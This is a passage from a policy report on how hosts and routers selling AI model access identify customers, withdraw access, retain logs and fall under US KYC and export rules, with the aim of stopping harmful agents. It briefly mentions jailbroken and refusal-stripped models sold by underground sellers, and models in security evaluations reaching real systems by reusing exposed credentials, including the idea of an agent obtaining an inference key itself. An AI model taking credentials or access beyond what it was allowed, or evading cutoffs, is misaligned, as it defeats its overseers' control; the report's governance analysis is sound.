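All the shares above cover only customers who use a router, and many large customers don't. *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), by the investment firm Activant Capital, estimated in August that OpenRouter handled 5–10% of the world's AI tokens. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately startups. Established companies tend to buy from very large clouds, such as Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's, where they already have contracts and security approvals. The shares also leave out what Chinese companies serve to customers in China through their own apps and clouds.

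OpenRouter data can miss most of a host's traffic because it excludes direct contracts. Fireworks says it processes 25 trillion tokens a day, according to Activant Capital, but Vantage recorded only 50 billion from it on OpenRouter on 26 August, or 0.2% of that. Adding the full 25 trillion to OpenRouter's traffic that day would give Fireworks a 58% share and raise the index from 820 to about 3,500. The higher figure isn't reliable either, since it includes direct sales for only one host. But because one company's contracts can quadruple the index, the OpenRouter figure is a poor basis for claims about the whole industry.

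The missing customers may also find it harder to replace their host. About 95% of Fireworks' tokens come from fine-tuned models, meaning models trained further on a customer's own examples. OpenRouter doesn't offer these. Activant Capital argues that fine-tuned weights perform worse on a rival's software, and that some hosts may not let customers take them elsewhere. An operator who had built an agent on a fine-tuned model would therefore lose more if the host refused to serve them than one who used the standard weights, so a scammer who expects to lose accounts has good reason to stick to the standard version.

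### Shared hardware behind different sellers

A host can rent the machines it uses. CoreWeave, Nebius and Crusoe rent graphics processors to other companies and also appear as hosts on Vantage's August list. CoreWeave said this year that more than half of its fleet now runs inference. Some of the smaller sellers on the list could therefore be renting from their competitors.

If twenty equal hosts served a model, the index would be 500, but if they all rented their machines in equal parts from the same four owners, the index for the owners would be 2,500. Hosts rarely publish whose machines they rent, so it is hard to tell how close the real market is to this. Some hosts certainly don't fit this pattern, since Tencent and Google own data centres, and Cerebras and Groq design their own chips.

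Sellers can share software as well as hardware. In March Microsoft added Fireworks' inference platform to Azure AI Foundry, its service for building on AI models. Microsoft bills the customer, while Fireworks' software runs the model. Someone Fireworks had banned might be able to use the same software by opening an account with Microsoft, much as a banned customer can return to a host through a router.

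Concentrated ownership of the machines would help against a host that ignores abuse, because the owner could end the host's lease. It would help much less against a single agent, because the owner knows which host is renting the machines but normally doesn't know who the host's customers are or what they send. The owner's only sure way to stop the agent would be to shut down every customer on those machines. The agent might then move to another host within a second, while the evicted host would still be looking for new hardware.

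## What hosts ask of a new customer and what they can take away

A host can close an agent's account without knowing who owns it, but to keep the owner from opening another, the host has to recognise them when they return. Whether it can do so depends largely on what it asked for at sign-up. Several well-known hosts of open-weight models ask for little beyond a payment method.

### Sign-up requirements

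OpenRouter lets a new customer sign up with a Google account, a GitHub account or MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet. Under its *Terms of Service* (2026), OpenRouter may also ask for an email address or other contact information, and customers must buy at least $5 of credits at a time. They can pay by card, through Alipay or in USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar.

Hosts that sell directly have similar requirements. Together AI and Fireworks AI both require billing information and a valid payment method, although Fireworks AI's *What happens when I finish my $1 credit?* describes a small trial that works without a payment method. Modular, a smaller host, gives free credits to anyone who opens an account.

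The table also includes two very large cloud providers and a university. Google's *Billing* covers the Gemini API, through which Google sells closed models. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* sets the terms on which Amazon sells other developers' models. UT HPC's *Terms of Use* apply to a service run by the computing centre of the University of Tartu in Estonia.

| Seller | What a new customer needs | Date of page |
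|---|---|---|
| Modular | An account | August 2026 |
| OpenRouter | A Google, GitHub or wallet login, then at least $5 in credits | August to November 2026 |
| Fireworks AI | An account for the $1 trial, then a payment method and billing profile | June 2026 |
| Together AI | Billing information and a valid payment method | 19 May 2026 |
| Google (Gemini API) | A project for the free tier, then a linked billing account | March 2026 |
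| UT HPC | A key that the centre issues to each customer, who may not share it | June 2026 |
| AWS (Anthropic's models) | Help with verifying identity and use, if asked | June 2026 |

Modular, OpenRouter, Fireworks and Together do not list an identity document or business registration among their requirements. They learn more about a company when it negotiates a deal. Large OpenRouter customers sign an order form under its *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026), and Modular reserves dedicated machines for customers on an enterprise plan.

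New accounts start with low limits, but they are high enough to run a single agent. Modular's lowest tier allows 600,000 tokens a minute, which is about seven agent requests at the OpenRouter average of 86,200 tokens each. At that rate, an average agent conversation of 112 turns would take 16 minutes if the free credits lasted that long. Fireworks caps new paying customers' spending at $50 a month, enough for four of the $11.50 tasks priced earlier.

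Spending limits rise with payment history. At Fireworks, a customer who has spent or added $50 can spend up to $500 a month. Google raises its cap to at least $20,000 once a customer has paid $1,000 and 30 days have passed since the first payment. Such rules protect the seller from unpaid bills, but they don't prevent a scammer who pays on time from getting higher limits.

### Identity checks for closed models

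Since at least January 2026, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* have required business customers to cooperate with reasonable requests "to verify Customer's identity and use of the Services". AWS sells Anthropic's models under terms with the same wording.

In April, Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a passport and a selfie, according to Didit's *KYC in the LLM Era*. "KYC", or "know your customer", is the financial industry's term for customer identification. Didit sells identity checks, so it has an interest in presenting them as unavoidable. It attributes Anthropic's check to distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the output of a better one. In February, Anthropic had published evidence that three Chinese developers had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to run 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax ran 13 million of them, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000.

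Didit inferred the motive from the timing. Anthropic introduced the check in a help-centre article, without giving advance notice or saying publicly whom it would ask, and Didit describes a backlash from users. Didit also asserts that every major developer of frontier models is running or preparing an identity programme, but it describes only Anthropic's in any detail.

Another of Didit's arguments applies to harmful agents as well as to copying. If new accounts are free, an abuser can replace banned ones faster than the seller can find them. Requiring a new document and a matching face for each account makes banned accounts more expensive to replace, and if the expense is high enough, the abuse is no longer worthwhile. This would probably deter a romance scammer more than an intelligence service, which can issue its own passports.

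### Why hosts of open-weight models check less

Companies that host Kimi have no secret model to protect, because anyone can download the weights. To them, someone who trains a model on Kimi's output is an ordinary paying customer. So they face little of the threat that, according to Didit, led Anthropic to ask for passports.

The fee on a small purchase can cover an automated check. Didit charges $0.33, which is what OpenRouter's 5.5% fee brings in on $6 of credits. Human review is much more expensive. If an employee who costs $30 an hour spends ten minutes on a suspicious account, the review costs $5, equal to OpenRouter's fee on about $91 of credits. Hosts keep a larger share of each bill than the router does, but they must pay for machines out of it.

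Losing customers probably matters more to hosts than the cost of the checks. Didit warns that an API customer kept waiting two days for a reviewer will be lost, and customers of an open-weight host can get the same model from its rivals. The low price elasticity that Demirer and colleagues found suggests that established customers are less ready to leave than this argument assumes. But the identity check would apply to new customers, who have no such attachment to a host.

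A host that checked its direct customers would still miss anyone who reached it through OpenRouter with a $5 purchase. OpenRouter's terms require customers to supply information it reasonably requests to confirm that they comply with a model's terms, so a host could demand checks as a condition of accepting OpenRouter's traffic. The host would then risk losing that traffic to less demanding hosts.

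Some hosts may not receive a label that tells one user from another. In *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*, OpenAI asks companies that build on its models to send a scrambled version of each user's name or email address, so that it can trace abuse to one user of an app. As of 29 August 2026, LLM Gateway, a smaller router, forwards a safety identifier to five of the 45 listings in its *AI provider information*: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft's Azure, and Microsoft's and Google's services for Anthropic's models. It sends none to Together, Fireworks, DeepInfra or Novita. Those hosts may not accept one, or LLM Gateway may not have built the connection.

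Hosts have reason to guard against payment fraud, but they can do so without learning more about the customer. Fireworks AI's *Billing Migration to Prepaid* asked customers to switch to prepaid credits by 1 July. Together makes customers who pay by bank transfer wait until the money clears. Prepayment leaves a host with less to lose from an anonymous customer, and cryptocurrency reduces the risk further because the payer cannot reverse the charge.

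### What a seller can withdraw

OpenRouter and Together have reserved broad powers over their customers' access.

| What the seller withdraws | Effect on an agent | What the terms permit |
|---|---|---|
| API key | The agent stops, unless its program holds another key | OpenRouter can revoke a key to protect itself, the customer or a third party |
| Account | Every key on the account stops | OpenRouter can close an account for any reason or none, "with or without notice". Together can act on a breach, a credible risk of harm or a legal requirement, and will take reasonable steps to give written notice first |
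| Balance | The agent has nothing to spend at that seller | OpenRouter keeps unused credits after a violation and otherwise refunds them within 30 days |
| Rate limit | The agent slows down | OpenRouter can limit a key on the same grounds as revoking it |
| One model | The agent must use another model or seller | OpenRouter can act on a suspected breach of the model's terms or at the provider's request, and will try to give notice but does not guarantee it |

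Contracts are therefore unlikely to prevent a cutoff. Together can act on a credible risk to a third party, such as the victim of a scam, without first establishing that the customer broke a rule. A mistaken cutoff also costs the seller little. OpenRouter generally limits its liability to the customer's payments over the previous twelve months or $100, whichever is greater, and excludes lost profits. If it wrongly stopped the shop's price-watching agent, the shop could usually recover no more than $100, even if it lost far more in sales.

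It is harder for a host to know when to use these powers. Under OpenRouter's terms, a customer's permission to use the service ends automatically with any violation, but the key keeps working until a person or a program turns it off. OpenRouter automatically screens prompts for malware and known child sexual abuse material, but this wouldn't catch a romance scammer, whose messages contain neither.

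Other terms suit closed models better than open-weight ones. OpenRouter tells customers that each model provider "retains sole control over access to its Model", and that a customer who loses access must resolve this with the provider. Anthropic does have sole control over access to Claude, but a host of Kimi controls only its own copy. The host would also struggle to handle an appeal, because OpenRouter doesn't tell it who the customer is.

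Warning a customer before suspending an account gives a scammer time to prepare another one. If an agent has been abandoned, though, a warning might reach the person whose card is still being charged for it, who could then shut it down properly. UT HPC promises to notify customers of a suspension and its reasons where feasible, so it can still cut off a dangerous agent first and explain afterwards.

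### Accounts used by someone other than their owner

Even a careful identity check at signup can't establish who will use the account later. A reseller can open an account and sell access to people the host has never dealt with. A company can give a whole team one key and forget to change it when somebody leaves. A thief who finds a key in published code can spend the owner's credits, and automatic top-ups, if turned on, will keep charging the owner's card to refill the balance.

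OpenRouter and Together ban resale, and OpenRouter allows each user only one account. Sakana AI's *Terms of Service* forbid customers to lend or share their credentials, and OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms* allow it to cancel credits that someone has tried to sell. Enforcement is difficult because OpenRouter also expects customers to build products that give their own users access to models, so an unauthorized reseller and a popular chatbot can both look from outside like one account serving thousands of people.

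Attackers have begun to use this market on a noticeable scale. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). It said attackers were combining freely available hacking programs, originally meant for testing a company's own defences, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The programs work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run on a large scale. They are also noisy and so easy to detect, although the agency expects that this may change.

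The agency did not estimate how many attacks used each source of access, or how many of the open models ran on commercial hosts, which could have cut off access, and how many on the attackers' own machines. It added that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, so better network defenses would help most victims sooner than stricter hosts would. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) had described the same market in July, when underground sellers were already offering AI hacking services and jailbroken models, which have had their safeguards disabled.

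If an attacker uses a stolen key, a passport check at sign-up leads investigators to the victim. Revoking the key still stops the attacker's agent, along with any legitimate program that uses the same key. The owner usually has good reason to cooperate, because OpenRouter holds customers responsible for all charges on their keys, including unauthorised ones. A reseller has less reason to cooperate because it profits from the traffic, and it may move its buyers to another account as soon as one closes.

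An agent could also find an inference key by itself. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that over the summer models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Those credentials gave access to other people's computers, but an inference key is also a secret credential, and an agent that could find and use one would not need to pass a sign-up check.

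### The case for light checks

Every identity check also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Together accepts customers from the age of thirteen, with a parent's agreement where the law requires it. Many people that age, and some adults, have no passport or bank card. For a student without a card, the Fireworks trial covers about 43 rounds of an agent's work at the prices assumed earlier, enough to learn how an agent operates. A passport requirement would shut out some of these users, while a professional criminal could still buy access from a reseller.

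Privacy is another objection to identity checks. Together's terms forbid customers to send passport or driver's licence numbers through the service. If Together began identifying people, it or a contractor would have to handle such data, and a thief might be able to link people's names to what they had asked a model. Didit advises AI companies not to hold biometric data themselves, but to leave it to specialists such as Didit.

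Didit also proposes a compromise in which sellers ask for documents only after a warning sign, such as unusually high volume or a suspicious pattern of requests. Most students would never have to provide them. But a volume threshold would miss a scam agent that spends $50 a month, and suspicious patterns would be found only if someone monitored requests for them.

Security researcher Bruce Schneier argues in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that companies' guardrails will fail in the long term as smaller, cheaper open models spread, including ones that run on people's own computers. He is writing about what models refuse to answer, but his argument also applies to sign-up checks, since someone who runs a model at home doesn't need a host. For now, the argument is weaker for the largest open-weight models, which few people can run themselves. Sign-up checks by those models'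 hosts could still make it slower and more expensive for a banned operator to return, provided that routers applied them too.

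## Whether cloud customer-identification rules reach people who only buy inference

A government could make hosts check customers' identities where they now choose not to. The United States has twice moved towards requiring suppliers of computing power to identify their users, first with a proposal in January 2024 and then with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The proposal covers people who rent servers and the rule covers companies that use hundreds of advanced chips, so someone who runs an agent on purchased tokens probably falls outside both.

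### The 2024 proposal for clouds

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that US sellers of "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS) verify who their foreign customers are. IaaS means renting out computing resources, such as servers and storage, on which customers run their own programs. According to the law firm Akin's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024), the proposal implemented two executive orders. President Trump signed Order 13984 in January 2021 in response to foreign hackers who rented American servers for their attacks. President Biden's Order 14110 of October 2023, on AI, led to a further duty to report foreign customers who train large models on US clouds.

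The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would require a provider to find out, before opening an account, whether the customer and its beneficial owners (anyone who owns at least 25% of the customer or exercises substantial control over it) were American. If they all were, the provider would have no further duties. Otherwise, it would have to collect the foreign customer's name, postal and email addresses, phone number, source of payment, and the network addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access. It would also have to verify the customer's identity and keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

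Foreign resellers would have the same duties, and a US provider would have to drop a reseller within 30 days if it knew the reseller had not fixed its failings. Providers would also certify their checks to the department every year and explain how they stop people who fail verification from opening new accounts, something few hosts of open-weight models now try to do.

Two other provisions could have helped stop agents if they had applied to hosts. The first let a provider earn an exemption from the identity checks by running an approved anti-abuse programme, and the department would look favourably on providers that joined a consortium to share abuse data. The second let the commerce secretary impose special measures against a foreign person or country that used US clouds for malicious cyber activity. Order 13984 describes these measures as prohibitions or conditions on accounts, so the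 secretary could in effect have ordered all US providers to cut off that person or country simultaneously.

The proposal has apparently stalled. Comments closed on 29 April 2024. In January 2025, Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order, on which the training reports depended, but he left his own 2021 order in place. In March 2025, AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed and not enacted. The November 2026 rule did not revive the proposal, because that rule amends the export regulations and does not change the part of the federal code where the customer checks would have gone.

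### Three buyers under the proposed definition

The proposed definition covers a service that provides "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" and lets the customer "deploy and run software that is not predefined". It includes free trials and sets no spending minimum.

Renting a bare graphics processor clearly meets the definition, because the customer can install any software they like on it and the definition lists bare-metal servers as an example. A foreign customer who rented one for an hour at $2.50 would have had to prove their identity.

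A dedicated endpoint is harder to classify. The host runs a model on machines reserved for one customer, who sends it prompts. The definition includes provider-managed services and machines reserved for one person, which suggests that dedicated endpoints count. But if the customer picks a model from the host's catalogue, the software is predefined, which weighs against coverage. The case for coverage is stronger if the customer uploads their own code to run beside the model. If they upload only fine-tuned weights, the answer depends on whether weights count as software, and a lawyer could argue that they are data that the host's software reads.

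On its ordinary reading, the definition does not cover someone who only buys tokens. The host has already chosen the model and the program that runs it, and a prompt is input to that program. But some hosts also run code that the model writes, which nobody has defined in advance. A regulator might treat that code execution as a covered service even if plain text generation is not.

These distinctions also determine where identification would stop in the supply chain. Suppose a host in another country rents processors from an American cloud and sells tokens from Kimi K2.5. The cloud would have to identify the host, but it would have to make the host identify its own customers only if the host counted as a reseller of infrastructure. A company that sells tokens arguably isn't one, so a scammer might be able to buy tokens from the host anonymously.

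Under the proposal, cloud providers might still have had to identify some agent operators, because the agent's own program has to run somewhere. An operator who ran it on a rented American server would be buying a covered service, even at $5 a month, but one who ran it on a laptop at home would not need a server account. A foreign operator could therefore have been identified through the server rental, the cheapest part of the system, but not through the far larger bill for tokens.

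### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Export controls had long restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office. BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover computing capacity provided through a cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. According to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, the Chinese company INF Tech later rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors through a data centre in Indonesia.

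BIS issued its new rule on 16 November 2026 and put it into force three days later, while still taking public comments. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau (Stan, 2026: *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

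The licence requirement in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to the movement of chips. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant volume of computing power", directly or indirectly, to or for certain organisations. These are organisations that are based, or have their ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country (one under a US arms embargo, such as China).

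A data centre's owner or operator may also need a licence if it starts serving such companies after the chips have arrived. Those that were already serving them before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS decides applications case by case.

Section 744.24 of the rule defines what counts as significant. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP), either at one data centre or across several that share work as a single system, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is roughly its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a processor released in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit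 numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. About 760 of them reach the threshold.

Reaching the threshold would take 2,500 of the weakest chips that meet one of the tests for control, which have a TPP of 4,800, according to *米商務省、先端AIチップの「遠隔利用」を輸出規制に* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun). INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell processors, each with a TPP of about 36,000, would total almost seven times the threshold.

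BIS requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" and find out whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, would have to check whether a customer registered in Singapore had a Chinese parent. For a Polish customer, it would only have to confirm that nobody in those countries owned or controlled the company. It would have no reason under this rule to find out who did own the company or what its programs were doing.

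### Whether a purchase of tokens counts as access to computing power

Much of the rule's language fits inference. BIS describes its target as computing power that "can be used for training or running of advanced SI models". (Under an executive order, the rule uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI".) BIS also exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops use to choose what to show each customer. These systems spend most of their time running rather than training, so exempting them would serve little purpose if the rule covered only training. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that the exemption excludes any system that generates text, images or software, even if it also makes recommendations.

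The rule also covers companies that act for a Chinese company. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, computing power is "for" a Chinese company when a customer from outside China is known to train models for that company, take part in the training or supply it with models. A host that rents machines in Thailand and sells a company in Shanghai access to Kimi might be supplying a model, but not if "supply" means handing over the weights.

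On the other side, BIS measures access by the performance of chips, and a customer who buys tokens does not control any chips. BIS has also held in several opinions that a foreigner who uses software on an American server without downloading it does not cause an export. Wiley concludes that the new rule narrows this exception but does not remove it. BIS describes the restriction as applying to overseas data centres, so a host that serves all its customers from machines in Virginia seems to be outside it, whoever the customers are.

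Running a model for a Chinese company can therefore probably count as giving it access to computing power, but it is unclear how a host that sells by the token would measure the amount. BIS also refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in others, so it is unclear whether a data centre has to add up the computing power it provides to all its Chinese customers. This matters to large hosts because many small customers could together exceed a limit that none approaches alone.

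Congress has considered a broader change, the Remote Access Security Act, which would treat some kinds of remote access to controlled technology as exports that need a licence. Introl reports that the House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate. It had evidently not become law by November 2026, since Wiley says export controls did not bar remote access until the new rule. The Act would make the policy more durable, because a later administration can rewrite a rule more easily than Congress can repeal a statute. It would not by itself require a host to identify someone who buys $5 of tokens.

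A separate January 2026 rule in the Federal Register makes "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" one of the conditions of a licence to send chips to China. The company that receives the chips must use these procedures to keep unauthorised parties, such as those on US restricted lists, from using the chips remotely. Checking names against those lists would not identify a scammer who is not on them.

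### How far below the thresholds one agent falls

An agent that performs one of the earlier $11.50 tasks each day would spend $345 and process 315 million tokens in a 30-day month. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, $345 would rent one for 138 hours, or 19% of the month. The agent therefore uses at most about 3,000 units of TPP on average.

The 2024 proposal left the technical conditions for training reports to later rules, but Biden's order had set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, and Kimi K2.5 has about 32 billion active parameters. At 315 million tokens a month, the agent uses about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

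| Duty | Threshold | The agent's monthly use | How far below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify foreign customers (2024 proposal) | None, but only for buyers of infrastructure | $345 of tokens | Excluded by type of service, whatever it spends |
| Report foreign training runs (2024 proposal) | 10²⁶ operations | 2 × 10¹⁹ operations | About 5 million times |
| Obtain a licence for remote access (2026 rule) | 12,000,000 TPP | At most 3,000 TPP | About 4,000 times |

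The training threshold would not apply to this agent, which isn't training anything, but the comparison shows how little computing power a harmful agent needs. The harm to victims does not depend on how much the agent spends on computing. Even if a regulator lowered the remote-access threshold to a hundredth of its present level, the agent's use would still be below it by a factor of forty.

A host could reach the threshold much sooner if BIS counted tokens and added customers together. Four thousand such agents process 42 billion tokens a day. DeepInfra served about 2.9 trillion through OpenRouter on 27 November, so a host of that size with machines abroad would reach the threshold if Chinese companies bought about 1.5% of its tokens. The share needed would actually be higher, because many tokens on OpenRouter cost less than this agent's average of $1.10 per million and so probably take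 less hardware to produce. The host would then have to find out who owned its customers, which is difficult if they buy through a router that doesn't name them.

### The argument for checks by suppliers of computing power

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposed that cloud companies identify customers who buy more than a set amount of advanced computing power and report the risky ones to the government. A cloud company can refuse a single customer, or cut one off after service has begun, whereas export controls on chips can block a whole country. Heim and colleagues developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which describes four possible roles for cloud companies between regulators and AI developers: protecting systems, keeping records, verifying what customers report, and enforcing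 rules by withdrawing service.

Their reasoning fits large training runs well. A developer who needs thousands of chips for months has few providers to choose from and signs a contract, and the bill shows roughly how much computing power the model took. The cloud provider can learn this without reading the customer's data. None of this holds when an agent's operator buys inference. Those purchases are small, automated and often anonymous, so the host has little to distinguish a scam from a student's project.

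This objection is stronger against monitoring than against identification, because a host would have to monitor every request but identify each account only once. Checking ten million OpenRouter accounts automatically, at Didit's price of $0.33 each, would cost $3.3 million, and having staff review one account in a hundred at $5 each would add $500,000. A company that sold for more than $7 billion could afford that. It is less certain that the checks would catch many harmful operators, because they could use stolen keys or resold accounts.

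### Privacy, small hosts and displacement

The records in the 2024 proposal would reveal far more about customers if model hosts had to keep them than if only server rental companies did. A company that rents a server may log in to manage it a few times a month, while an average agent conversation on OpenRouter has 112 turns. From a log with the time and network address of each access, a reader could learn when a person consulted a model, how often, and perhaps from where. The host would have to keep that log for at least two years after the person stopped. The department proposed encryption and limits on sharing the records, but it also intended them to be available for law enforcement requests. Americans would be affected too, since a provider can't tell that a customer is American without checking.

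Small hosts would bear a larger burden for their size. A host with $500,000 in yearly revenue would spend about an eighth of it on compliance if it needed one full-time employee at $30 an hour to run the checks, answer the department and prepare the annual certificate. The drafters anticipated some of this by letting each provider fit its programme to its size and risks, and by letting a company that only resold another's infrastructure adopt its supplier's programme. A similar arrangement for inference might let small hosts rely on a router's checks, but they would then depend on how well the router did them.

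BIS expects the 2026 rule to create little paperwork. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, it estimates a net increase of about 970 reports a year, which would take 440 hours in total, or about 27 minutes each, and cost $16,720. The commercial effects look much larger. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to a summary of its research in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm also reports that Nvidia told partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four countries in South-East Asia. Some of the delayed or cancelled business may resume once companies obtain licences.

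The rule may also change where inference runs. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers may train their models at home and run inference overseas. They would still need to keep their use of American chips below the threshold or find someone with a licence. If a developer publishes its weights, hosts elsewhere can also serve the model to their own customers without providing the developer with any computing power. The rule therefore does little to reduce the number of hosts an agent could use.

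Customer checks would push buyers to foreign providers more easily than chip controls do. The 2024 proposal applied to US companies and their foreign resellers, so a customer who disliked the checks could go to a foreign company with its own machines. The 2026 rule covers American chips in foreign data centres, even when another company has built them into its own equipment. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip limits against countries that tolerate evasion. A government could extend customer checks to hosts abroad by attaching them to the chips, as the January 2026 licences for China already do.

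### What the required records would reveal about an agent

The ownership checks in the 2026 rule could expose a large operation run by a foreign state. If a group in China rented a thousand H100s through a company in Singapore and ran its own agents on them, the data centre would have to look for the Chinese owner and obtain a licence or stop. The same group could run a few hundred agents on purchased tokens without approaching the threshold. The espionage campaign that used Claude Code likewise relied on a hosted service.

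The 2024 proposal would have produced almost no records on a scam agent with an American operator, or on an agent abandoned by a bankrupt company in Ohio, because the provider's duties ended once it had established that the customer was American. If that company had been Canadian and had hosted the agent's program on an American server, the cloud provider would have held a phone number and perhaps the name of an owner who could switch the agent off.

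Even a complete customer file would not show which customer's agent was causing harm. The proposed log of network addresses could help in some cases. A website under attack can record the address the agent's program connects from. If the program runs on a rented server, the cloud provider that owns the address can look up the tenant. A model host that kept the proposed log could search it for the same address, which would work if the program also called the model from there. But if the calls came through OpenRouter, the host's log would contain OpenRouter's address, and only OpenRouter could have recorded the agent's.

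## Services that keep no logs or remove refusals

A host can use its customer records to see who pays for an account, but it usually needs the text of the prompts and replies to find out that someone is using the account for a romance scam. Many hosts promise not to keep that text, and a few run models on hardware that stops them from reading it. Others sell models altered to no longer refuse requests.

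Sellers often advertise the lack of logs and the removal of refusals together as "private" or "uncensored" AI, but a service can have one without the other. A model altered to remove refusals can run on a host that logs everything. A host may also store prompts for months even if it never trains on them, and even a host that stores nothing handles each prompt in readable form while the model runs.

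| Feature | What the host can still see | What it can still cut off |
|---|---|---|
| No training on prompts | All text, including whatever it stores | Any account, with old prompts as evidence |
| No storage of prompts (zero data retention) | All text while it serves a request, then only account, payment and usage records | Any account, and any request that its software flags on arrival |
| Encrypted hardware | Account, payment and usage records, but no text | Any account or model, without knowing what the customer asked |
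| A model altered not to refuse | Whatever its storage and encryption allow | Any account, and the altered model itself |

The host can close an account in all four cases, but it is less likely to identify the right one when it has less text to review.

### Retention and moderation on OpenRouter

In spring 2026, OpenRouter's *Providers* listed 73 hosts. OpenRouter marked 68 of them as not training on prompts, 42 (58%) as offering zero data retention, and only five as requiring moderation: Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic, Cohere, OpenAI and OpenInference. Those five carried about a fifth of the tokens in the preceding month. Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell mainly closed models, carried two-thirds of that share.

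Some hosts screen prompts but don't have the moderation label. Google, for example, runs safety classifiers, which are programs that sort text by risk.

LLM Gateway's later list shows a similar pattern of retention. On 29 August, it gave 23 of its 45 listings a retention period of zero days, although Microsoft, Google and Amazon each appear more than once. The two routers describe AtlasCloud differently. OpenRouter marked it as offering zero data retention, while LLM Gateway says the host's retention varies by service. Both may be right, because OpenRouter negotiates special terms with some hosts.

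OpenRouter has also loosened its definition of zero data retention. In June, *Zero Data Retention* defined it as a host not storing data "for any period of time". By November, OpenRouter had changed the definition to no routine storage after processing, with an exception for suspected child sexual abuse material. Both definitions allow a host to hold text in memory to speed up repeated prompts. OpenAI may keep encrypted cache data on its machines for up to 24 hours.

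Some hosts further limit their promise not to store data. Mistral's *Zero data retention* limits the option to requests that the company can answer without storing anything, and customers have to ask for it. Doubleword, a smaller host, excludes batch jobs and keeps what it calls operational metadata.

Customers can't easily check these promises. *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)*, the documentation for another router, Tangle, explains that the router skips independent operators when a customer asks for zero retention, because Tangle cannot verify which provider those operators actually use.

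The zero-retention promise also does not cover usage records. OpenRouter does not delete a customer's activity logs on request, so an investigator could still obtain a zero-retention account's metadata.

### How encrypted inference works

Ordinary encryption protects a prompt on its way to the host, which then decrypts it to run the model. Confidential computing decrypts the prompt inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, which is a sealed part of the chips that the rest of the machine cannot read.

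Phala, one of the hosts on OpenRouter's list, runs models this way. According to AI Productivity's *Venice AI Now Offers End-to-End Encrypted Inference via Hardware Enclaves*, Phala and a company called NEAR AI also operate the enclaves behind two privacy modes that Venice, a seller of private AI, launched in March 2026. Venice AI publishes the procedure, which relies on Intel's TDX technology for the main processor and Nvidia's equivalent for the graphics processor:

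1. The host starts the model inside the enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that stays in the chip, so the host's staff and operating system see only scrambled data.
2. The customer's program sends a random number and asks for an attestation report. The report contains that number, a fingerprint of the code in the enclave, and a public key for encrypting messages to it. The hardware signs the report with a key of its own.
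3. The customer's program checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the fingerprint matches the code it expects. It also checks that the random number is the one it sent, since a dishonest host could otherwise replay an old report, and that nobody has turned on debug mode, which would let the host inspect the enclave.
4. The program encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can read it. Venice relays the scrambled text.
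5. The enclave decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the reply for the customer's program.

As BastionLab points out, a report without a trustworthy signature would prove nothing, because a machine running different code could send the expected fingerprint. Even a valid signature proves only which code is running, so the customer still has to know, or trust someone who knows, that this code doesn't leak prompts.

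Cohere also sells the same protection as Phala for open models, including Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. In its *Encrypted Vault Overview*, Cohere promises that neither it nor the cloud operator can read the text.

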